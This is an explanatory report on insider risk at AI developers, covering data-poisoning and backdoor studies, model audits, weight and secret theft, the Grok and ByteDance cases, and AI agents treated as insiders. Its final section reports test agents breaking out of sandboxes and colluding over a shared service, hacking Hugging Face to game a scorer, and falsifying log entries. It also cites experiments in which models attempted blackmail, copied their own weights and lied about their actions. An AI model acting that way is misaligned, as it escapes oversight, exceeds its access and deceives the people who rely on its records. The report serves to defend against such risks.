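In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether attackers need far more poisoned data for larger models. Researchers used to describe poisoned data as a percentage of the training set, which suggested that they would. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

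The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. Larger models received more text, as is common practice. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. They chose this harmless behaviour partly because they could measure it without further training.

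The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. An attack counted as successful if it raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, by more than 50. The successful attacks ended with increases above 200. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a form of post-training. They trained an existing model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The fine-tuning experiments are more relevant to insider risk because staff and contractors handle fine-tuning data directly. Souly and colleagues caution,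 however, that there is less research on the feasibility of infiltrating contractors than of poisoning the web.

The result affects how the example developer should check its labels. Suppose an attack needs 250 altered examples, and a colleague rechecks 200 randomly chosen items and recognises every altered one among them.

| Size of data set | Share rechecked | Chance of finding none of the 250 |
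|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2% | 0.98²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.2% | 0.998²⁵⁰ ≈ 61% |

The recheck would almost certainly catch the attack in the smaller set but would probably miss it in the larger one. The developer therefore needs to recheck a fixed share of its data rather than a fixed number of items. The sample sizes are invented, and the figure of 250 comes from one simple backdoor, so the developer shouldn't treat 250 as a safety threshold.

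Banerjee and Aarne write that the study by Souly and colleagues suggests a small number of samples can poison language models of any size. That claim goes beyond the experiments, which tested models only up to 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training would survive realistic post-training. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German gradually weakened as they continued training the model on clean text.

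Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor planted during pre-training survives later training on clean data. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, with 0.1% of the pre-training data poisoned to make the models run a command chosen by the attacker. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer.

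With one kind of trigger, the largest agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle-sized agent and 13.1% for the smallest. With another kind of trigger, even the largest agent did so on only 10.5% of prompts. The poisoned agents scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so those scores did not reveal the poisoning.

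This work extends the 2025 study but doesn't replicate it. All three models saw the same amount of text, so the experiment couldn't test whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as the training data grow. The main runs also used about 100 million poisoned tokens (fragments of words), compared with about 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The largest model still sometimes produced the command when only 0.0005% of its training data, or about 500,000 tokens, was poisoned.

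Hu and colleagues assume that the attacker is an outsider and that the company's post-training data are safe. An insider who can alter those data may have an easier task, since the altered examples don't have to survive the earlier stages.

### Protecting the data and the release

Banerjee and Aarne's first proposal is to secure the infrastructure so that nobody can make a secret change. For the weights, they recommend a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. If anyone alters the file, its hash changes. The example developer could record the hash of the version it tested and regularly compare it with the hash of the version customers are using. This would catch a release engineer who swapped in different weights.

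Checking a model's weights against a fixed hash would not catch an engineer who interfered during training, because the weights are constantly changing then. The company could save the weights, settings and data at every step so that an auditor could reconstruct the run, but Banerjee and Aarne expect storage to become a bottleneck. A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. Saving the weights alone at each of 100,000 steps would take 20 million gigabytes.

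The proposed safeguards for training data are storage that nobody can overwrite, approval by more than one person for any change, and a record of where the data came from and how the company processed it. Such storage, like a digital signature, can't correct labels that were already wrong when the data was stored, so the second approver has to check the examples as well as the request to store them.

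The company should also protect its filters, for example by dividing the work so that no employee understands the whole filtering process. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that this slows people down and concentrates power in the few who do understand it. A company with five roles could hardly manage it. A more practical measure for the example developer is to add some examples that the filter should reject and check whether it does. If they get through, someone may have weakened the filter.

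More than one person should authorise a model before its release, and someone independent should confirm that the running version is the one they authorised. The log should record who approved the model, what tests they ran and how they expected it to behave. If the model later gives an odd answer, investigators can compare it with the expected behaviour.

### Why an accurate filter may not stop an insider

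The second proposal is data auditing, which means checking the training examples themselves. Auditors use filters to search for poisoned material, and other tools to try to trace a model's behaviour back to the examples that caused it.

Let N be the number of poisoned documents that must reach the model and t the share that the filter removes. An outsider who can't see the filter needs to plant about:

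N / (1 − t)

If N is 250, an attacker must insert 25,000 poisoned documents to get past a filter that removes 99% of them, and 250,000 if it removes 99.9%. Banerjee and Aarne make a similar calculation for a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens. Even with the 99.9% filter, the attacker's text would make up only 0.00029% of the total. They conclude that filters need to be extraordinarily accurate, and point out that real filters also discard good data.

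The calculated thousandfold increase in the number of documents an attacker must plant is a serious obstacle for an outsider, but much less of one for an insider. The formula assumes that every poisoned document has the same chance of getting through the filter, whereas a data engineer who can run the filter can discard the documents it catches and submit only the ones it misses. The number needed then falls back to 250, however accurate the filter is on average. The developer should therefore limit who can test examples against the filter, and log those tests.

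Some poisoned data may look harmless to any reviewer. Banerjee and Aarne cite experiments in which a model acting as a judge could not pick out the poisoned examples even after the researchers told it how the attack worked.

### Looking for hidden behaviour in the finished model

Third, Banerjee and Aarne propose auditing the model. A black-box audit studies its answers, while a white-box audit also examines its weights and internal calculations. They recommend doing both throughout training, but think black-box audits are unlikely to find a backdoor or a secret loyalty.

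Lamerton and Roger's experiments support this view. They trained models to favour a particular politician under a private condition, then tried five standard ways of questioning them. Auditors who didn't know whom a model favoured never found the loyalty. Even when auditors knew the name, none of the five exposed it in more than 17% of attempts.

Checking the training data worked better. The researchers used another model as a monitor to rate 100 training conversations for signs of trouble. When 12.5% of the training data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. At 3.125%, one of three was. A random sample of 100 would contain about 12 poisoned conversations in the first case, so the monitor probably gave most of them a lower rating. One correct warning may still be enough to start an investigation. However, the counts are small, and an insider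 who knew about the monitor could try to write examples it would overlook.

The most extensive work on examining finished models comes from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. It began in 2020 and later expanded from finding backdoors, which it calls Trojans, to removing them. In the final report, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, describe two main methods of detection:

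- **Weight analysis** looks for unusual statistical patterns in the weights. It is fast and works best on small models when the analyst has others to compare them with. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint.
- **Trigger inversion** works backwards to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It was arguably the most successful method in the programme's tests but needs much more computing.

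Both are harder to use on large language models, because the number of possible inputs is enormous and a trigger may be an idea or the course of a conversation instead of a phrase. Reese and colleagues call traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for these models. White-box access therefore lets an auditor examine more but does not guarantee that the auditor will find anything.

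They also found "natural" Trojans, which arise when a model accidentally learns a misleading shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker may be able to exploit these too. Because such weaknesses can arise by accident, finding one during an insider investigation doesn't prove that anyone planted it. Nobody can yet remove a backdoor without damaging the model and also be certain that nothing remains. If the example developer finds a backdoor, going back to an earlier version of the model may be safer than repairing the current one.

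The TrojAI programme concentrated on models from elsewhere, whose buyers often can't see the training data. But the example developer has its own data, code and logs, so it can look for an insider's change directly as well as for its effects.

As a last layer of defence, Banerjee and Aarne recommend AI control, which means running a model on the assumption that someone may have compromised it. The company monitors the model, restricts its tasks and isolates it from important systems. This can limit the damage from a backdoor that every earlier check missed.

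### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with a research team's model training. It said the interference had not affected its commercial products or large language models. People had claimed online that the interference involved more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost tens of millions of dollars, which ByteDance said was greatly exaggerated. The next month, news reports said the company was suing the former intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), alleging unauthorised changes to code.

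The dismissal and the company's accusation are documented. But the accusation is a claim by an employer that was suing the person it accused, not a court's finding, and the larger damage figures came from rumours that the company denied.

If the accusation is true, the attack belongs on the training branch of the sabotage tree. In STRIDE it is tampering with the training process, and also denial of service if it stopped colleagues from finishing their work. It is elevation of privilege too if the intern did something the account was not supposed to allow. The per-element table would prompt a team to ask about all three.

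A threat model would have shown the need for a second person to approve changes to any code that colleagues' training jobs run. In its public statement, ByteDance did not make clear whether it had such a rule. Approval helps only if each job checks that it is running the approved code. At the example developer, the training program could record a hash of its code and settings at the start of each job and stop if the hash differed from that of the approved version. A researcher could still experiment freely in a separate area, where a mistake or sabotage would spoil only their own work.

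### The changes to Grok's instructions

The Grok case concerns a running system. In May 2025 Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that also answers posts on the social network X, began bringing up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI blamed "an unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change was an instruction to give a specific response on a political topic, which xAI said violated its policies.

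xAI had already given a similar explanation in February 2025, after Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025), xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval.

Grok's answers were public, so there is no dispute that it gave them, but the only explanation for them comes from xAI. The company did not disclose who was responsible for the May change, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) points out. Its explanation also may not cover everything Grok said that month. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had not clarified whether the same change caused Grok's comments questioning the Holocaust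 death toll.

In STRIDE, both changes are tampering with the release configuration. A threat model would have listed the system prompt as an asset and included the question of who could change it alone. xAI said that someone had circumvented its review process for prompts in May. The weakness was that the running service accepted a prompt that had not passed the review. The example developer can avoid this by having the service reject any prompt without a second person's digital signature, just as it rejects a version of the weights without a signed test result.

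If xAI's account of the February incident is accurate, the company already had warning that one employee could change the live prompt. Three months later, someone changed it again. Blaming an individual may be fair, but it doesn't prevent others with the same access from doing the same thing.

After the May incident, xAI promised checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Outsiders can now spot a suspicious instruction, but only if the published prompt is the one in use.

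That July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler", as NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported. xAI blamed an update to code that feeds into the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), and this time did not allege an unauthorised change. On his weblog, the programmer Simon Willison observed that one of the instructions xAI blamed did not appear in the history of its published prompts. He described xAI's publishing process as manual and recommended updating the public copy automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

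The July update also shows that an authorised change can do as much harm as an unauthorised one if nobody tests it first. The example developer should therefore run its tests on the complete service, including the system prompt and filters, and repeat them whenever any part changes. The second approver could then read the service's new answers as well as its new instructions.

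## Insiders who copy model weights and research secrets

When an insider copies weights or research secrets, the company still has its own copy and the service keeps working, so there may be no strange model output or failed test to investigate. An employee who passed the example developer's weights to a competitor would give it a finished model, while one who passed on the training method would help it build its own.

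### Thirty-eight ways to steal the weights

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024), a US research organisation, catalogued the routes to such a theft. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at leading AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. They listed 38 attack routes in nine categories. An insider could use most of the categories, as these examples from the example developer show:

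| Category | Routes | What an insider might do |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploit a flaw in training software that nobody has updated |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Log in with a colleague's password |
| Undermining the access controls | 4 | Take a secret key on which the login system depends |
| Bypassing the access controls | 3 | Copy a backup instead of the main store |
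| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Train an imitation on the model's answers |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Leave a microphone in a meeting room |
| Physical access | 7 | Plug a device into a server |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tell an outsider which supplier to attack |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Take a bribe |

"Human intelligence" covers attacks on people and organisations, such as bribery, extortion and placing a trained candidate in a job. RAND points out that recruiters can lie about who they are. A spy can pose as a campaigner for openness to win over an engineer who believes strongly in it, and the engineer may never learn who received the files they handed over.

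RAND sorts attackers into five classes. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, use the same ones:

| Class | Roughly comparable to | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateurs | One person with limited skills, for several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2. Opportunistic professionals | One capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
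| 3. Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4. Leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 specialists, for a year | Up to $10 million |
| 5. The same institutions' top priorities | 1,000 specialists, for years | Up to $1 billion |

Insiders are in the third class, despite having far less money and skill than a syndicate, because they start with access. RAND groups the two together because defending against them costs about the same, even though the defences only partly overlap. An employee recruited by an intelligence agency is a harder case, because the agency belongs to the fourth or fifth class and can add its own tools and money to the employee's access.

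### A table of routes compared with a tree

The experts then scored how feasible each route is for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), which gives 190 scores (38 routes × 5 classes). Each score is an estimate of how likely a single operation is to complete that one step against an average technology company with basic security. A step counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps remain.

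Unlike an attack tree, this table doesn't show how steps combine. If a thief must both steal a password and get the files past the monitoring, two separate scores don't give the chance of doing both. The table also doesn't show that better monitoring would obstruct several routes at once, as it did in the outsider's tree. RAND does warn that strong protection against hacking can't make up for weak protection against bribery or break-ins. In a tree, hacking, bribery and break-ins would be alternatives under an OR node.

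The table is much better for finding routes a team has forgotten. One of the 38 is "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data". After reading this line, a team at the example developer would ask about the nightly backup and might find that the monitoring ignores it. The team could use the table to find missing branches and a tree to work out what each attack would cost.

The scores for the third class are hard to apply to insiders. Each score is based on the member of the class who is best at that attack, so a high score could reflect the abilities of a disgruntled employee or an outside gang. A team concerned about its own staff would have to rescore that column for each role.

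### Five levels of security

RAND matches the five classes of attacker with five security levels, SL1 to SL5. It generally puts a defence at the lowest level whose attackers could realistically use the route it blocks. Each level includes the requirements of all the levels below it.

| Level | People with access | Vetting and training | Isolation of the weights | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
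| SL1 | Relevant groups of employees | Basic security training | Mostly in a cloud provider's guarded data centres | A log of which account opened the weights, and when |
| SL2 | Relevant employees, including the whole development team | Regular training and mock phishing attacks | On servers, never on laptops | A log that nobody can edit, and searches for stray copies |
| SL3 | Up to 100 with limited output, 50 with direct access on an isolated network and 20 who can make copies | Background checks for everyone, and extensive screening every six months for those with access | In a few central places, on dedicated machines | Checks by staff and by software that looks for unusual activity |
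| SL4 | No one person or pair can physically reach the weights without further approval | A reliability programme for those with direct access, and occasional integrity tests | In a separate installation whose hardware limits outgoing data | An alert for anything outside a short list of understood behaviour |
| SL5 | Nobody works with the system alone | Protection equivalent to that for top secret information | On a completely isolated network or in special tamperproof hardware | Armed guards and frequent inspections of every device |

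The treatment of insiders changes most between SL2 and SL3. RAND states that SL2's threat model excludes insiders and that they are one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company at SL2 may therefore be well defended against many professional hackers but have no particular protection against its own engineers.

At SL3, even authorised staff can no longer read the weights file directly, except on an isolated network that no storage device may enter or leave. Otherwise, they use programs that return only the model's answers or a limited amount of other output. At least two people must approve changes to sensitive code, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve any full copy of the weights. An outside team also tests the defences with an employee's credentials to find out what an insider could do.

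The caps on numbers would do nothing for the example developer, which has only five staff. The rule that stops staff from reading the weights file directly would help most. SL3 also requires a security team of at least two dozen people, so a small firm could adopt some of its controls but could hardly claim to meet SL3.

RAND's experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some said the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access was cut to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Some thought SL3 was enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

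### How slowly can a thief copy a model?

Model weights are large, which favours the defender. A company can let researchers run any code they like on the systems that hold the weights, as long as it limits how much data they can take out. One of RAND's examples is a limit of 1 gigabyte a month per researcher. At that rate, one person would need about 83 years to copy a 1,000-gigabyte model.

A thief may not need all of it, however. Weights stored with less precision still work fairly well, and part of a model may be enough to be dangerous. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful content is at most a tenth of the full size. For the remaining 100 gigabytes, the time depends on how many people work together:

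- One researcher would need 100 months, or more than eight years.
- Ten researchers would need ten months.
- Fifty researchers, the largest number of accounts in RAND's example, would need two months.

A hacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need no accomplices. RAND also suggests keeping total output below 1% of the weights' size per year, which would be 10 gigabytes here. The two example limits conflict for a model of this size, since a single researcher's allowance is already 12 gigabytes a year. The company should set the total first and divide it among the researchers. At 10 gigabytes a year in total, the theft would take ten years however many people took part.

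The experts also disagreed about limits on output. Some called them extremely useful and easy to work under, while others said they were ineffective and would seriously harm legitimate work.

### Why ideas are harder to lock up

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the work from weights to what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as a new model design, a way of cleaning data or a trick for running the model faster. They consulted twenty experts through a workshop in May 2025, written answers from people who could not attend, and follow-up interviews.

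A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, whereas stolen weights provide only one model. The thief needs enough computers, data and skilled staff to use the method, and the advantage ends when others discover the same method. Some methods, such as a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code, are too long to memorise. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. For example, the idea behind the transformer, the design that modern language models are based on, is short enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

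They list 44 routes and count six as new. The new ones are watching from outside a building, watching from inside it, reading over someone's shoulder, drawing secrets out in friendly conversation, getting them through former employees, and poisoning a model's training data so that it later passes secrets on. The other 38 differ slightly from the 38 listed in 2024. For example, the later list drops training an imitation on the model's answers, and adds seduction and AI coding assistants that reveal code an employee isn't allowed to open.

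Two trees for the example developer show the difference. This one is for the weights:

- **A competitor has the weights (AND)**
  - **Reach a copy (OR)**
    - Use an account that can read the weights store
    - Use the nightly backup
    - Have the security administrator grant access
  - **Move 1,000 gigabytes out of the company (OR)**
    - Send it over a connection that the monitoring ignores
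    - Carry it out on a laptop or drive

And this one is for the training method:

- **A competitor has the training method (OR)**
  - **Documents (AND)**
    - Open the code or the design notes
    - Upload, print or photograph a few pages
  - **Memory (AND)**
    - Learn the method at work
    - Explain it to the competitor, perhaps as its new employee
  - **Conversation (AND)**
    - Discuss the method at a conference or in a café
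    - Be overheard or questioned by someone who understands it

Every way of stealing the weights involves moving a huge file, so the company can concentrate its defences on that step. The ways of stealing the method have no step in common, and two of the three branches may leave no trace on any computer.

| Control | Effect on the weights | Effect on the training method |
|---|---|---|
| An allowance of 1 gigabyte a month | A full copy takes one person 83 years | A 20-kilobyte description uses a fifty-thousandth of the first month's allowance |
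| Access only through a program | Staff can use the model without holding the file | Staff have to understand the method to apply it |
| Closing an account on the last day | Ends the person's access | Leaves the person's memory as it was |
| A ban on copies outside the central store | Software can search for large stray files | Copies exist in notes, slides and chat messages |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalisation as the main defence, dividing the knowledge so that few people have all of it. They define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, in addition to the levels for weights. At ISL2, teams share sensitive work only with those who need it. ISL3 adds formal lists of who may access each compartment. ISL4 separates the compartments with encryption, and at ISL5 nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

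Suppose the example developer's method consists of a recipe for choosing the data and a schedule for training. If the data engineer knew only the recipe and the training engineer only the schedule, an attack along the "memory" branch would require both of them. But the training engineer reads the labelled data every day and could probably work out much of the recipe from it. To prevent this, the company would have to hide the data from the person who trains the model on it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that the rule against belonging to two compartments is especially hard on AI research, where people often have to combine ideas from several areas.

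A company can choose different security levels for weights and insights, such as SL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights. That may be sensible if it expects thieves to want the weights more, but it also accepts the risk that a departing researcher could take the insights to a competitor.

### The Google engineer

The best-known prosecution over AI secrets concerns documents instead of weights. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the US Justice Department's indictment of February 2025, he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files contained trade secrets about the chips, networking equipment and software Google uses to train and run large AI models in its data centres. During the same period he was in talks to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company and then founded another.

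Prosecutors said he copied text from Google's files into a note-taking program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. They also said a colleague scanned his badge at the entrance to a Google building in the United States in December 2023, while he was in China.

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The law allows up to 15 years in prison for each espionage count and 10 for each theft count.

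The case follows the "documents" branch of the tree for the training method. His account could open the files, so the first step took no effort. The second step was to get the text out, and changing its form was enough to do that for about a year. Software that looks for a protected file may not recognise the same paragraphs in a new PDF. The badge record correctly showed that someone had scanned the badge, but not who was carrying it.

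None of SL3's limits on copying weights would have applied to these files. Two ISL3 measures are more relevant, one that restricts copying and pasting from sensitive documents and one that labels files and limits what programs can do with them. An employee could still retype a page or photograph the screen, but doing that for 1,000 files would take far longer and give colleagues more chances to notice.

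Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the indictment, without naming Ding or Google, as an example of the risk from former employees. The case is a better example of the risk from current employees, because Ding uploaded the files while he still worked at Google, before any exit interview would have taken place.

### What developers promise, and who does the vetting

A company's claim that it protects its model weights means little unless the company specifies which attackers it has in mind. In May 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, revised its published safety policy so that its "ASL-3" security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. By this it meant people who had, or could request, lasting access to the systems that process the weights. At the example developer, this exclusion would apply to everyone except perhaps the data engineer.

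Such an exclusion is at least stated openly. A promise to meet SL2 has a similar gap, but a reader would have to look up RAND's definition to find it. RAND also says that its levels are neither a complete standard nor a scheme for checking compliance, so a company that claims to meet one is reporting its own judgement unless an outsider has tested that claim.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts what would do most for AI security. The resulting priorities include vetting designed for people with access to sensitive AI capabilities, but participants did not rate it among the ten most important. Two of those ten would protect weights with special hardware, which reduces the number of people a company has to trust.

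Gekker and colleagues disclose that several of them work for, or helped found, companies that could profit from the recommendations. Some of the group wrote one or the other of the two RAND reports, so the three publications are not independent of one another.

Vetting looks for uncertain signs of risk before or during employment. RAND cites a US Defense Department report which found that in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of passing on information, others had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. That is a reason to make reporting easy, but the figure doesn't measure how many honest employees behave the same way, and in most of the cases nobody noticed anything. Even repeated screening would not reveal a person who decides to steal only after receiving an offer from a competitor.

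The other proposal is reporting to someone outside the company. At SL4, RAND wants staff to know where to report suspected illegitimate access, including to the FBI if a senior member of the organisation is involved. Participants in the study by Gekker and colleagues ranked trusted systems for sharing incident reports among AI companies, industry and government as the second-highest priority. Confidentiality matters because a company whose weights were stolen by an employee would be reluctant to tell its customers or competitors how it happened.

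### What the restrictions cost

RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and for interpretability research, the study of a model's internal workings, needs full access to the weights and so breaks the rules of SL3. Strict access controls could therefore slow people looking for backdoors as well as those who might steal the model. Researchers could continue their work in isolated rooms, but RAND accepts that these cost more and are hard to provide for many researchers.

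Protecting ideas is more intrusive than protecting files, because the company also has to control conversations and travel. ISL4 includes strict rules on foreign travel, a duty to report relationships, reviews of publications, and remote work only from approved places. ISL5 forbids remote work on the protected insights and includes living quarters on site. The experts didn't dispute that such measures are expensive, but they disagreed about whether an organisation's secrets justify the expense. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted the need for the most elaborate physical defences, while most of those from intelligence work considered them essential.

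Monitoring can also damage the trust that makes people report problems. RAND's SL4 includes occasional tests of employees' integrity, although RAND says it is unclear how well such tests predict behaviour. Some forms of testing do seem to deter misconduct. An employee who discovers that a tempting offer was a test may become more careful, but also less willing to tell the security team about a mistake.

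Whistleblowers are at particular risk because their actions can look like theft. Suppose the example developer's evaluator finds that someone has falsified a safety test and wants to show a regulator. The evaluator would open files, copy a few pages and send them outside the company, the same steps as in the "documents" branch. At SL3, the company may have told employees that it will aggressively prosecute tampering with sensitive files. At ISL4, it may plant false details in documents to trace leaks, which would identify a whistleblower just as effectively as a spy.

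Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include protection for whistleblowers, starting at ISL2. RAND's reports don't measure whether this protection is enough to offset the monitoring added at higher levels. At the example developer, a reporting channel on the company's own systems would be of little use to someone who suspected the security administrator, because the administrator can read the audit log and see who used the channel. The channel would have to run outside the company, and the rules on confidential files would have to specify clearly which documents an employee may share through it.

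## AI agents treated as insiders

An AI agent is a model that acts through tools and accounts instead of only answering questions. A company might give one a login to read internal documents, run programs and change code. The agent then has authorised access, gains knowledge of the company's systems from whatever it opens, and could do harm without exceeding its permissions. Some researchers therefore now count agents as insiders.

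### The case put to government agencies

Pistillo and colleagues address the US government and reduce its definitions of insider risk to two elements: authorised access, and actions that can damage national security, intentionally or not. They argue that AI models now fit both.

They cite GenAI.mil, a US military service with more than 1.3 million users, as an example of the access AI agents have. Staff can use it to build agents that work with the military's most sensitive unclassified data. Other models run on classified networks.

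Pistillo and colleagues base their discussion of harmful actions mostly on experiments in which models leaked information, attempted blackmail, sabotaged tasks, tried to copy their own weights, gained covert access to restricted tools or lied about what they had done. They concede that behaviour in a contrived test doesn't show what a model will do in real use. Harmful actions also include mistakes. A model that puts a classified paragraph in the wrong document has caused a "spill", the term officials use when a careless clerk does the same.

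Most existing insider programmes refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so they may not cover models. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing each model in the conditions where it will work, monitoring it continuously, and adding controls that would prevent harm even if the testing and monitoring failed. They also want agencies to define in advance which behaviour would lead to a model losing its access.

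Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people, which goes further than their argument supports. Access and harmful actions are enough to make a model an insider, but many defences against employees also depend on what people want and fear. Pistillo and colleagues don't examine whether those defences would work on a model.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

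In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI intended the agents to have no internet access and no contact with one another.

The sandboxes shared an internal service from which agents could install software, and that service could reach the internet. The agents used it to leave messages for each other, and then exploited previously unknown flaws to get online through it. They broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

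Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated an attack on Hugging Face by AI agents. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI had unintentionally set many of them impossible tasks. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. They were trying to get past a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include.

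For Hugging Face this was an attack by outsiders, but for OpenAI it began as insider misuse. According to OpenAI's technical report, the first message board, in May, required no break-in because the agents used a shared login that the company had given them for installing software.

A team could have drawn a trust boundary around every sandbox and still missed that a service connects two agents if both can write to it and read from it. The agents' isolation from the internet also depended on how secure that one service was. STRIDE's reduction shortcut makes the mistake easier because it lets a team analyse many similar elements as one. A team might naturally draw twelve hundred identical agents as a single circle, which leaves no arrows between the copies. The team should draw at least two copies, along with every service they share, and ask what one could leave there for the other.

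OpenAI had warnings from late May, when an internal team noticed the message board and forbidden internet access. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July after an outage, tightened it and resumed the evaluations two days later. It linked its agents to the attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

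OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI checked this claim on an attack it had already studied closely.

The outside investigation has limits too. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but OpenAI could redact non-public information. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They did not check OpenAI's own report. The incident is also weaker evidence about ordinary office agents than about tests of powerful models with their safeguards off. OpenAI later found that adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold.

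### How far an agent resembles an employee

Access control carries over to agents almost unchanged. It may even be easier with agents, because a company can create an account for a single task and close it an hour later. But each copy of an agent needs its own account, because a shared login like the one OpenAI used makes it harder to tell which copy did what.

Monitoring also applies to AI agents, and a company can record an agent far more closely than most employees would accept. But the agent must not be able to alter the record. Wijk and colleagues found false entries, all small in scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, because agents had found ways to make one command look like another.

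AI agents differ from human insiders in motive. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI's agents needed money or resented a manager, so the usual warning signs would have revealed nothing. The tasks were a better clue. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board during the attack. A company has more control over an agent's tasks than over an employee's debts, because it can withdraw an impossible task or reward the agent for reporting one. OpenAI is now training its models to report such tasks.

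An employee who steals risks dismissal and prison, but it is doubtful that comparable penalties would deter an AI agent. Some of OpenAI's agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, to gather information for the group. This evidence is imperfect, because the agents that recruited them often chose ones that had little time left and so little to lose. Still, it would be unwise to assume that the prospect of failing a task or losing access will restrain an agent.

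Instead of a background check, a company can test a model on thousands of tasks before giving it any access, which it could never do with a job applicant. Rare behaviour can still get through. Suppose a coding agent misuses its access once in 10,000 tasks. A trial of 1,000 tasks would show nothing about 90% of the time:

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

If the company then runs 200 copies that each do 50 tasks a day, it should expect an average of one misuse a day. These numbers are invented, and the 90% figure assumes that the tasks are independent. But copies of one model share the same weights, so a backdoor or a misunderstanding could affect all of them at once.

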